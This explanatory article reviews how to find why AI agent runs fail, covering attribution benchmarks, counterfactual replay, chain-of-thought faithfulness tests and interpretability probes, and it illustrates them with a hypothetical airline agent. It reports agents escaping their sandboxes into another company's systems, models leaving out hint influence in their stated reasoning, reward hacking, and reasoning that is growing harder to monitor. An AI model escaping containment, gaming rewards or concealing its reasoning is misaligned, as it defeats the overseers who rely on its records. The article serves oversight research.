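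Zheng and colleagues report that on the long runs, the five large commercial models scored between 25% and 39%, and the seven much smaller models between 0% and 11%. This is a wide gap, although they write that the commercial models only modestly outperform the smaller ones.

The small models nevertheless contained more information about the faulty step than their answers did. Zheng and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates whether a step is the faulty one from the numbers inside a model as it processes that step. With Qwen 7B, which has 7 billion parameters, the probe found the faulty step in 47.6% of short runs and 28.6% of long ones. The model's own answers identified it in at most 14.3% and 7.1%, across three prompts.

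Part of this gap may come from training. The probe learned from labelled runs, so it could pick up the annotators' habits, such as blaming certain kinds of step, while the prompted model saw no labelled examples. A further experiment suggests that the model itself had at least some of the information. The researchers identified components that focused on the faulty step and strengthened their influence on the components that produced the answer. Qwen 7B's answers then improved to 30.2% and 10.7%. This method also used labelled runs, but only to choose the components.

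Another difficulty is that the steps after a mistake can look worse than the mistake. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent clicked the wrong thing at step 12 and landed on an irrelevant web page, and its attempts to recover also went wrong. In the airline run, the refusal at step 7 is much easier to notice than the note at step 3.

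Two recent methods therefore trace errors backwards. FALAT (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has a language model label how suspicious steps depend on each other, for instance whether a step introduces an error or builds on an earlier one. Its best results on Who&When were 46.0% for short runs and 29.1% for long ones. SOAP, from Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, scores each step from a model's internal activity, then passes some of the suspicion about later steps back to the earlier steps the model drew on most. With a 9-billion-parameter model, it reached 47.6% for short runs and 34.5% for long ones. The studies tested different portions of the runs, so differences of a few points between them mean little.

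### Why are the scores hard to interpret?

An answer that disagrees with the label may still be right. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 Who&When runs and considered the label uncertain in 14, sometimes for more than one reason. In nine runs, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In five, two agents shared the blame. For example, one asked the other to click a button that didn't exist, and the other clicked something unrelated. In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step.

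These doubts affected the scores. GPT-5 agreed with 53% of the labels that Ma and colleagues considered certain and 7% of those they considered uncertain. On the long runs, numbering the steps in the prompt and including a reminder of the annotators' instructions raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 6% to 24%, so the low original scores were partly due to a poor prompt.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts independently label 220 failed runs for their benchmark, TraceElephant. The experts' agreement was 0.72 on the responsible component and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement. They then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed on a single label, though this can't remove an ambiguity in the run itself.

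Missing information makes the task harder. Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not the full text it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that this prevents reliable attribution in at least 21% of Who&When runs. In TraceElephant, where the logs include the agents' inputs, the best method that only read logs found the right step in 30% of runs, compared with 17% without the inputs and the description of the system. Results from Who&When may therefore not apply to developers who have the full logs.

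Benchmarks also define the decisive step differently. Chen and colleagues look for the point at which failure becomes inevitable, and take each agent's duties into account. Suppose the airline had a second agent whose job was to check notes against booking records, and that agent approved the false note. Chen and colleagues would blame the approval, because until then the system could still have caught the error. Under Who&When's definition, the decisive step would still be the false note.

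*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) defines the step that caused a failure differently, as the earliest change to the database after which the correct actions can no longer produce the right result. In the airline run, that is the cancellation at step 6.

Even a high score can be misleading. Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step, without reading anything, was correct for 67% to 96% of the failures they studied. In most of these failures, the agent stopped before finishing, for example by passing a customer to a human. No single action made success impossible, so the label went by convention to the point where the agent gave up, normally near the end. Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) had a decisive step that the researchers could verify by replaying the actions. On those, the last-step rule did little better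 than chance.

Their remedy is to compare each method with the best rule that uses only a step's position:

gain = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best positional rule

If always naming the last step is right 75% of the time, a method with 80% accuracy gains only 5 points over that simple rule. In Naagarajan and Streif's comparison, none of the methods they tested showed any gain on runs where the agent gave up, although several published methods kept a clear advantage on other collections of runs. Including the gain seems a sensible minimum for any report of attribution accuracy, since the simple rule's accuracy can be calculated from just the labels and the lengths of the runs.

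A run may also have no single decisive step. If a customer asks an agent to change two bookings and it gets both wrong, the run still fails if only one mistake is corrected. For such cases, Rafi and colleagues define a decisive set, the smallest group of steps that would lead to the right outcome if all of them were corrected. Their experiments focus on the single-step case because the benchmark has one label per run.

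Researchers can avoid most disputes about labels by causing the failures themselves. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs. Its creators inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed, so they know which step they altered. This is much stronger evidence than an opinion about a log, but inserted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones agents make themselves. An agent that sometimes fails anyway could also fail after a harmless insertion, which would give a few runs the wrong label.

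### How does counterfactual replay work?

The definition of a decisive step describes an experiment, and with suitable software a developer can carry it out. Counterfactual replay restores a run to an earlier point, changes one thing and lets the agent continue. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use the following procedure:

1. Choose a step t and a replacement action a′.
2. Restore the agent's context and the outside world to their condition just before step t.
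3. Carry out a′ instead of the original action and give the agent the result.
4. Let the same agent continue on its own to the end, and check whether it succeeded.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times, because the agent may act differently each time.
6. Do all of this again with the agent's original action in place of a′.

The last step is a placebo. An agent that gets a second chance may succeed even if nobody has corrected anything, and the placebo measures how often that happens. If Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and each version runs k times, the score is

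causal repair = (1/k) Σ Y(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Y(t, a_t)

where a_t is the original action. The table shows how this might work for the airline agent with k = 5. A run succeeds if the ticket is intact and the customer knows why the agent can't move the flight. The results are invented.

| Step | Replacement | Successes with replacement | Successes with original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
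| 2 | Read another page of the policy | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 |
| 3 | Write a correct note | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 points |
| 6 | Look up the booking instead of cancelling | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +80 points |
| 8 | Write a different final report | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 |

The extra page of policy at step 2 made no difference. Restarting there gave the agent another chance to write the note, which it often got right. Without the placebo, changing step 2 would appear to rescue 60% of runs. At step 6, the original action always leads to failure because it cancels the ticket.

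With five repetitions, each run counts for 20 points, so these scores are rough. A developer who needs to explain one important failure would want many more repetitions.

### Does testing a diagnosis settle it?

Ma and colleagues built DoVer, an early system of this kind for teams of agents. A language model divides a failed run into separate attempts, guesses what went wrong in each, and rewrites a plan or an instruction at that point. The agents then continue from there three times. On Who&When tasks, 17.6% of the continuations succeeded, compared with 27.5% on a set of easier questions and 49% on mathematics problems.

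Those numbers include any successes the agents would have had on a second try anyway, because DoVer wasn't compared with rerunning the agents without an intervention. Ma and colleagues also asked the model to criticize and revise the final answer in 26 of the failures, and this rescued none of them. That shows the usual kind of self-correction wasn't enough, but not how often restarting the agents would have worked.

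DoVer could also show that a diagnosis was wrong. In one run, the language model blamed an agent for not finding a data file. DoVer told the agent to open the file, which it had already opened, and the run failed again.

Many tests were inconclusive, however. Of 99 attempts on one set of Who&When tasks, 16% clearly supported the diagnosis, 21% refuted it and 58% gave no clear answer, usually because the agents didn't carry out the new instruction. In one case, the correct instruction was to jump to the bottom of a web page, but the agent could scroll only one screen at a time. After Ma and colleagues added a tool for this and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could repair three of the previously inconclusive cases. The agents had failed in those cases because they lacked an ability, so finding a faulty step would not have fully explained the failures.

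### How often can a model find a repair?

Canale and Soulis used replay to test diagnosis. Their agents handled refunds, product recalls and damaged stock in the simulated back office of an online shop. The researchers kept a failure only if the agent also failed at least two of three fresh attempts and succeeded in no more than 20% of replays of its original action. This left 62 failures, with an average of 66 steps.

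Thirteen models each read the full log of every failure and proposed one replacement action at one step. They could not pass advice to the agent, because the software removed or shortened free text. Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair, at +51.3 points (95% confidence interval 40 to 63). Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, at +32.3, but reached +47.4 when allowed more reasoning. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, so the results don't establish a ranking.

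When the researchers picked steps at random and replayed the agent's own actions, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Subtracting the matching placebo left a score of −0.6 points, which is practically zero.

One failure shows how much the choice of repair matters. An agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and finished after 44 steps, but its email to the customer was incomplete.

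- Nine models rewrote the email at step 43. The agent then succeeded in four or five of five continuations, compared with one of five for the original action.
- Two models had the agent look up a particular order at step 34. It then succeeded three times, compared with none.
- Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the amount of a refund at step 42. The agent then failed every time, although it succeeded three times with its original action, so the score was −60 points.

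A reader of the log might find all three diagnoses plausible. Replay showed that two were helpful and one was harmful, and that the failure could be repaired at either of two steps.

Always choosing the last step did not work well here. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +28.1 points when it had to change the last step and +45.2 when it could choose which step to change. Agreement with other models was also a poor guide to repair success. GPT-6 Astra picked the most commonly chosen step more often than any other model but came eighth in repairing failures.

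For five of the 62 failures, no model produced a continuation that repaired the run. A single action may not be enough to repair a run that contains several independent mistakes. On average, the models scored +13.4 points on failures where the final check found three or more kinds of problem, compared with +73.5 where it found only a missing refund and a missing or incomplete email.

Canale and Soulis also tested whether models could prevent failures. A model monitored each run without access to its outcome and could replace one action, just before the agent did something irreversible. Three of the four models that took both tests did about equally well at prevention and diagnosis. On the same failures, GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 for diagnosis but only +30.6 for prevention. It often intervened early by making the agent read something, and the agent could still repeat its mistake afterward.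 A model that diagnoses failures well is therefore not necessarily the best choice to supervise an agent.

All these results come from one simulated business, and one small model produced 41 of the 62 failures. The finding that models can repair about half of such failures may not hold for stronger agents. When the researchers tried to collect failures from a better agent, they found none that met their criteria.

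### What if two steps share the blame?

ReplayRCA needs someone to propose a correction. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) instead keeps everything before a step fixed, has the agent choose that step again and continue from there, and repeats this many times. If failures become much rarer, the original choice at that step may have mattered.

However, choosing again at one step also means choosing again at every later step. Suppose the airline agent writes a correct note half of the time and, after a false note, has a 10% chance of noticing the contradiction just before cancelling. Restarting at step 3 saves the ticket in 55% of runs, but so does restarting at step 1 or 2, where the agent did nothing wrong. Restarting at steps 4 to 6 saves it in 10% of runs, and restarting at step 7 or 8 never does.

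Shah's rule attributes the failure to the latest step at which choosing again has a statistically clear effect. This correctly rules out steps 1 and 2, but the answer can depend on the number of repetitions. With 20 repetitions, an effect of 10 percentage points at step 6 may be indistinguishable from zero, and the rule would select step 3. With several hundred, the effect would be clear, and the rule would select step 6, the last point at which the agent might have stopped. Both answers are informative, but a developer has to know which one the method is giving.

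When two mistakes cause a failure only in combination, testing one step at a time overstates their total effect, just as removing one necessary component at a time does. Suppose a ticket is lost only if the agent both writes a false note and skips a final check, and the agent repeats each mistake 30% of the time when it redoes that step. Redoing either step alone lowers the probability of failure from 1 to 0.3, a drop of 0.7. Redoing both lowers it to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, a drop of 0.91. The two separate drops add up to 1.4, more than the drop from redoing both steps.

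Shah instead divides the total using Shapley values. A mistake adds 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21 to the probability of failure if it comes first and 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 if it comes second. Each mistake is assigned the average, 0.455, and the two shares add up to 0.91. In a test with these probabilities and a third, irrelevant step, Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two mistakes and approximately 0 for the irrelevant step.

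That test used an artificial model of a run, built so that the right answer was known. It confirms that the calculation works, but not that it gives useful answers for real agents.

### Can a run be restored exactly?

Replay depends on the restored run matching the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment where some tool calls fail at random. They saved and restored 24 states and confirmed that the restored data were identical to the saved data. They then continued each run with a fixed script, so that no language model could add variation. Of the 24 restored runs, 9 diverged from the live run when 5% of tool calls failed, and 20 diverged when 20% failed.

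A computer takes its random numbers from a long sequence, and the saved data did not include the original run's position in that sequence. The restored runs therefore had different tool failures. Once the researchers also restored the position, all 24 matched the live run at both failure rates.

Comparing restored copies with each other would not have revealed the problem, because the five copies of each state all started from the same wrong position and always matched. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore recommend that researchers publish a replay certificate, a measurement of how often restored runs match an unaltered original. They found no earlier study of agents' failures that reported one.

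In the experiment, the divergence never changed the final result, partly because the script kept retrying failed calls. A comparison between a correction and a placebo can remain fair if both start from the same imperfect copy, though it may describe a slightly different run from the one that failed. A researcher needs an exact match to say what would have happened in one particular run, but can estimate how often a correction helps as long as the restored runs behave like the original on average.

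Canale and Soulis reduce the risk by using an environment with no randomness. Their software repeats every recorded action up to the chosen step and checks that each result matches the original. The language model remains unpredictable, so they repeat each continuation. Controlling the model's randomness isn't always possible. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to a model run by an outside company, none of the four repeated calls gave the same text.

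### A repair is not always the original cause

In the invented replay of the airline run, correcting step 3 and correcting step 6 each scored +80 points. The false note at step 3 led to the failure, but looking up the booking at step 6 would have prevented it. Canale and Soulis acknowledge the same ambiguity in their test. If an agent skips a policy at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40, a model can get full credit either for making the agent read the policy or for correcting the refund.

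This scoring suits an operator who wants the task to succeed. But a developer who wants to know why the agent misreads fares needs to find step 3, and might stop looking too early if step 6 gets a high score.

Testing several steps can help separate the two. If corrections at steps 3 and 6 both work, step 3 is the better candidate for the origin, provided the original action there was a mistake. Replay can't show whether it was, because an agent might succeed after a reminder to read the policy even if it had read the policy correctly the first time. So somebody still has to compare the note with the booking record.

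### Which actions can't be replayed?

Developers can safely repeat actions in a simulation or on a copy of a database, but they can't restore the earlier state after a bank has made a payment, a customer has read a message or a supplier has shipped an order. Shah's method therefore leaves out real tools with side effects and uses imitations that always respond the same way.

Recorded results can replace real tools only while the agent repeats its recorded actions. If a correction leads the agent to search for something new, the log contains no result for that search. In a small test on *τ²-Bench*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that 52 of 56 regenerated calls had departed from the recorded path.

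Replay also requires preparation. Ma and colleagues could not use the logs published with Who&When, because the agents' messages alone were not enough to restore a run. They had to rerun the tasks with software that saved the state at every step. An airline that had kept only the conversation with its customer would also be unable to restore the run.

Even with complete records, the airline would have to replay the run in a test copy of its reservation system, with a program simulating the customer. If the corrected agent explained that the fare allowed no changes, the simulated customer might accept this, while the real customer might have argued, asked for an exception or cancelled anyway.

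## Do an agent's stated reasons or internal activity explain its actions?

Replay can show that a correct note would have saved the airline customer's ticket, but neither replay nor the log of actions shows why the agent misread the fare. Many models, however, write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they act. Researchers with access to a model can also examine the numbers it computes internally while it produces each output.

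People who work with agents already rely on the agents' written reasoning. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) combined interviews with a survey of 115 people and found that software practitioners understand agents mainly through what they can observe directly, such as outputs, changes and reasoning traces.

Investigators of serious incidents may have little evidence besides an agent's stated reasons. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environments and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts how METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened. Their evidence was a message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. METR could not query the main model involved, and its 91-page report doesn't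 contain the word "activation" or "interpretability".

Such text explains an action only if it is faithful to what actually produced it.

### Planting a hint

The most common test of faithfulness works as follows:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that the user believes it is C.
3. Keep the cases in which the hint changed the answer.
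4. Check whether the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

If adding a hint changes an answer from A to C, the hint had an influence, so a complete account of the reasoning would mention it. The faithfulness rate is the share of changed answers for which the stated reasoning acknowledges the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the best-known version of this test, which Yanda Chen and colleagues published in 2025. They inserted six types of hint into questions from MMLU and GPQA, two tests of academic knowledge. When a hint influenced their answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful explanations were longer than the faithful ones, so a more detailed explanation isn't necessarily more honest. Reinforcement learning on final results improved these rates modestly before the gains levelled off. When such training led models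 to exploit hints for a higher reward, they mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of six types of hint, for 41,832 runs in total. The hints changed 10,276 answers, or about 29% of those given with a hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. They also varied with the type of hint. Models acknowledged 53.9% of the hints that appealed to the user's opinion and 35.5% of those that appealed to consistency.

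These percentages depend heavily on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints about the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance (κ = 0.06). Small differences between models therefore mean little, and Young's rates aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

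Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models recognize the influence and suppress it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a developer whose harness stores only an agent's final messages would lose most of these acknowledgements.

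When a model doesn't mention a hint, the rest of its reasoning may still be true. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites a reply arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to try answer C first, and the model might then find a sound argument for C and report it accurately. That explanation would be incomplete, but a reader could still check the argument. Hint tests are better at detecting omissions than at measuring how much of the remaining text is true.

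A rate measured in one situation may not apply to others either. Young cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. All these tests use questions with a single answer. A developer could adapt them to agents by planting the hint in a tool result and treating the next tool call as the answer. In the airline example, the booking record might include a remark that this customer has changed flights before. If the remark made the false note more common, the developer could check how often the agent's reasoning mentioned the remark.

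### Which sentences make a difference?

Researchers can also test the reasoning text by changing it. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each sentence affected a model's final answer. The study used a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. It examined one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, and the solutions averaged 144 sentences.

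They cut each solution off just before a given sentence and had the model continue from there 100 times. They then compared the final answers with those from 100 continuations that kept the sentence. If the model wrote nearly the same sentence again, the continuation revealed little about the sentence's effect, so they counted only replacements with a different meaning. The sentence's importance is

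Σ p′(A) × ln [p′(A) / p(A)]

where p(A) is the share of continuations that end in answer A when the sentence stays, p′(A) is the share when a different sentence replaces it, and the sum covers all answers.

One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. A quick argument gives 20, because each of the five digits corresponds to four binary digits. But the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and the leading zero doesn't count, so the answer is 19. Suppose that with a sentence about the leading zero, the model answers 19 in 90% of continuations and 20 in the rest, and that without it the shares are 40% and 60% (these figures are invented). The sentence's importance is then

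0.4 × ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.1) ≈ 0.75

A sentence with no effect would score 0, but a misleading one can score highly because the formula measures the size of a change, not whether it was an improvement.

Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or went back on an earlier idea had the most influence on the model's answer. Calculations had less, although they changed the answer most in a cruder test, where Bogdan and colleagues stopped the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately. This is probably because a calculation supplies the result, but the model will usually do that calculation anyway once it has chosen a plan. The plan is therefore the first place to look for why the model reached its answer.

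*Thought Branches* (2025), a follow-up, points out that when a sentence is removed from a reasoning model's reasoning, the model often brings the idea back later, much as an agent may look up a booking again after a developer deletes the record. The paper therefore also measures how the answer changes when the idea is absent from all of the reasoning.

This method could suit agents well, because a developer can measure the effect on the next tool call instead of the final answer. The harness doesn't have to carry out the call, so the developer can repeat the step 100 times without affecting a customer's ticket. At step 3 of the airline run, the developer could remove a sentence about the fares that allow changes and count how often the agent still wrote the false note. The evidence so far is limited, because Bogdan and colleagues' main results come from 20 mathematics solutions by one fairly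 small model.

### Is reasoning about hard tasks more informative?

In a hint test, the hint supplies the suggested answer, so the model doesn't need to reason its way there. Defenders of written reasoning can reply that the text should be more informative when the model can't solve a task internally, because it then has to write down intermediate results that people can read.

There is good evidence that some tasks require written reasoning. In the addition test by Sinha and colleagues, models could do far more in a single turn when they reasoned first. *Thought Anchors* shows that on problems near the limit of a model's ability, particular sentences changed the final answer, though it made no comparison with easy problems. In earlier experiments that Young describes, Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and the effect on the answers varied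 considerably from task to task.

Written reasoning can also be useful for monitoring even if it leaves things out. According to OpenAI's report on the July incident, which Henry quotes, the company's current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That system wasn't running at the time, so this is OpenAI's estimate rather than a test result. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends investing in such monitoring alongside other safety methods, but warns that it misses some misbehaviour and that its usefulness may be fragile.

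One concern is that as models improve, they will find fewer tasks hard enough to require written reasoning. Lindsey (2026), a member of Anthropic's interpretability team, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

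The argument from difficulty is also weaker for individual steps than for whole tasks. A project that takes an agent days may require a written plan, but many of its steps are easy. Reading a fare rule and writing one line about it takes little reasoning, so at step 3 the airline agent could have made its mistake without writing anything that explained it.

### Does the next action match the stated intention?

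An agent often states in its reasoning what it will do next, and the tool call shows what it did. A developer can compare the two on the action, the object it applies to, and any condition the agent set for itself. The table makes this comparison for the airline run, using invented reasoning.

| Step | Stated intention | Tool call | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Record that the fare allows changes | `write_note`: "Fare allows changes" | They match, but the fare allows no changes |
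| 4 | Find flights on 19 May | `search_flights`: 19 May | They match |
| 6 | Confirm that the ticket keeps its value, then cancel | `cancel_booking`: K7Q2MX | The agent skipped the check |

A program can compare dates and booking numbers exactly, but a language model or a person usually has to interpret the stated intention. To make this easier, the harness could require the agent to fill in a short form before each important call, stating the intended action and expected result. The program could then also compare the expected result with the actual one. Filling in the form might change how the agent behaves, perhaps for the better if it prompts a check.

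A mismatch at step 6 would be a good reason to stop the cancellation and ask a person. The stated intention may still have been true, because an agent's plan can change between the reasoning and the call. A match proves even less, since the agent's action at step 3 matched its stated intention exactly and the agent was still wrong about the fare.

A match also doesn't show that the stated intention caused the action. Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, asks whether a chain of thought is "load-bearing" or justifies an answer that the model had already chosen. A developer can test this by editing the stated intention and having the model choose its next call again. If the agent cancels in 95 of 100 attempts after writing that it will cancel, but in only 10 of 100 after the developer changes this to leaving the booking alone, the text has a large effect on the action. If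 the agent cancels about 90 times with either version, something else in its context probably determined the action.

### What can internal activity show about one step?

As a language model processes text, it converts each piece into a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list in a series of layers. Activations contain information that may never appear in the model's output, but people can't read them directly. The three methods below translate them in different ways.

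A probe, like the one Zheng and colleagues trained to find faulty steps, looks for one thing in the activations. If h is the list of activations, the probe calculates

p = σ(w · h + b)

where w contains one weight for each number, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability. To train it, a developer needs examples with known labels, such as contexts in which a fare does or doesn't allow changes. Applied just before the airline agent wrote its note, the probe could indicate whether the model already represented the fare as changeable.

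Probes need little enough computation to run continuously. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) describes practical systems at Anthropic and Google DeepMind that use probes to detect attempts to misuse models, for example to get help with weapons or hacking. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports on probes that detect an internal signal accompanying reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended.

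A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it, as the experiments in *Represented but Not Used* illustrate. The airline agent might represent the fare correctly and still write the wrong note.

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a label for each concept. It learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and describes any set of activations as a sum of a few of them:

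h ≈ b + f1d1 + f2d2 + f3d3 + …

Each d is a feature, each f is its strength, and training keeps most strengths at zero. A person or a model has to work out what each feature represents, usually by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. The dictionary can have gaps, so a missing feature doesn't show that the model lacked the concept.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried to avoid this extra training by using the model's own neurons, the individual units that make up part of each layer. Selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

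The newest of these methods translates activations into ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models together. One converts activations h into a text z, and the other tries to reconstruct h from z alone. Training minimizes the average squared error

‖h − AR(z)‖²

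where AR(z) is the reconstruction. If the second model can recover the activations, the text must contain much of their information. The versions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

This training doesn't directly reward true or even readable text. The text stays readable because the models had first learned to write summaries, but it often contains invented details. For a passage about a royal dynasty, for instance, a translation might mention a king who isn't in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the translations for several neighbouring words. They therefore use the translations to form hypotheses, which they check in other ways.

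In their most useful example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Translations of the model's internal activity suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. Reading the model's output alone would have revealed the Russian answers but probably not their cause.

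They also tested whether the translated content affected the model's output. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the translation indicated that it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the translation, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's activations. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half of the time. This supports the translation, although the failures show that it didn't capture the whole plan.

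The next table gives invented examples of what each method might find just before the airline agent writes its false note.

| Method | Possible finding | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 92% probability that the model represents the fare as changeable | Labelled examples of fares |
| Sparse autoencoder | Strong features for "exception to a rule" and "permission" | A dictionary, and a correct interpretation of each feature |
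| Translation into text | "Airline rules, date change permitted for this passenger" | A separate check for invented details |

Any of these findings would suggest that the agent had misread the fare before it started writing, rather than just choosing the wrong words. To find out why, a developer could change the policy text and see whether the finding disappeared.

### How reliable are these tools?

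In December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed its priorities. For years, the team had mainly tried to explain neural networks fully by breaking them into understandable parts. Over the preceding year, it had turned to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including detecting misbehaviour that isn't evident from a model's written reasoning and investigating why Claude and other systems did things nobody wanted. Lindsey writes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its context drove the decision.

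According to 新浪网's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese account of the update, the team doesn't yet consider methods that read internal activity reliable enough to be the main safeguard, but finds them useful for catching problems that people might miss when reading a model's text. To find causes, it combines them with experiments that change the context or have the model act again. This is sensible because a translation of internal activity can suggest an explanation that nobody had considered, and an experiment can show whether it is right.

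Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Henry quotes their view that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments, agents and long chains of thought. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also says that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

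False alarms also add up over a long run. If a probe flags 1% of harmless steps, and its errors are independent, 63% of harmless 100-step runs will have at least one false alarm. A developer could require several alarms before stopping an agent, but might then miss a single disastrous step such as the cancellation.

### What happens when information leaves the model?

The methods above examine one inference, or a short stretch of text, at a time. Researchers have begun to look at longer stretches. For example, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) present early work in *Circuits Updates* on sparse autoencoders for activity averaged over a whole conversation turn. But an agent's information also travels through files, databases and other people, where there are no activations to read.

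Suppose that at step 3 the airline agent's model had activations that represented the fare as probably changeable, but the agent's note recorded only that the fare allowed changes. If the harness then removed the booking record to save space, the model would have only the note to rely on at step 6, and its activations might represent the fare as changeable with no doubt. A perfect reading of those activations would show that the model represented the cancellation as safe. It would not reveal the earlier doubt, because the note had omitted it.

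To connect the two steps, a developer needs a record of where each piece of information came from. The harness could label every note, file and summary with the step that produced it and list which ones the model received at each later step. The developer could then follow the note from step 6 back to step 3 and examine the activations there. This is easy for one note but harder when an agent merges ten files into a report or when a customer repeats something the agent told them earlier.

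Subagents add a further difficulty if they run on different models. Activations have no common format across models, so a probe trained on one generally won't work on another. The developer would need separate tools for each model, and the subagents would still exchange only text.

Developers don't have to store all the activations of a run. If they give the same model the exact context of a step again, it will compute practically the same activations. To do this, they need the full context of each step and continued access to the model. An airline that rents its model from another company usually can't see the activations, so it would have to ask the provider to investigate. Even the provider may be unable to investigate if it no longer has the model running. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could no longer query the main model behind the July break-in.

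## What should an explanation of a run contain, and for whom?

Logs, replays, written reasoning and internal activity can each supply part of an explanation, but few people need all of it. A customer who has lost a ticket needs two sentences rather than a 200,000-token transcript, but a developer needs more detail than that to fix the agent.

### Who is asking?

The table shows what four people might ask about the airline run. One of them is a passenger whose assistant dealt with the agent, so the passenger has no conversation to look back on.

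| Who asks | Question | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Why is my ticket gone, and can I get it back? | The agent misread the fare. Ask the airline to reinstate the ticket. |
| Developer | What should we change? | Make the cancellation tool check the fare first. |
| Auditor | Did the agent follow the rules? | It asked for consent, but it tried to change a fare that allows no changes. |
| Passenger | Can I contest this? | Yes. The booking record contradicts the agent's note. |

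The developer's answer doesn't explain the misreading. The developer can still add a fare check before anybody knows the cause, because the check would have saved the ticket whatever led the model to write the false note. The auditor has to look beyond the log entry that records the customer's consent, because the customer agreed to a switch that was never possible.

*Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026), a survey led by Canada's Vector Institute, also separates audiences by what they need. It adds regulators, who need incident records in a standard format. For people affected by an agent they didn't use, it suggests appeal portals and reports on how the agent treats whole groups. Such reports could reveal discrimination, but the passenger also needs the record of this one run.

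The survey lists seven things that should be open to inspection. In the airline run they would be:

- Intent: to move the flight to 19 May.
- Beliefs: that the fare allows changes.
- Plans: to find a new flight, cancel the old booking and transfer its value, along with any alternatives the agent rejected.
- Memory and state: the agent's working notes.
- Tool inputs and outputs: for example, the booking number and the record that came back.
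- Policies: the airline's rules and any safeguards in the software.
- Outcomes: the cancelled ticket.

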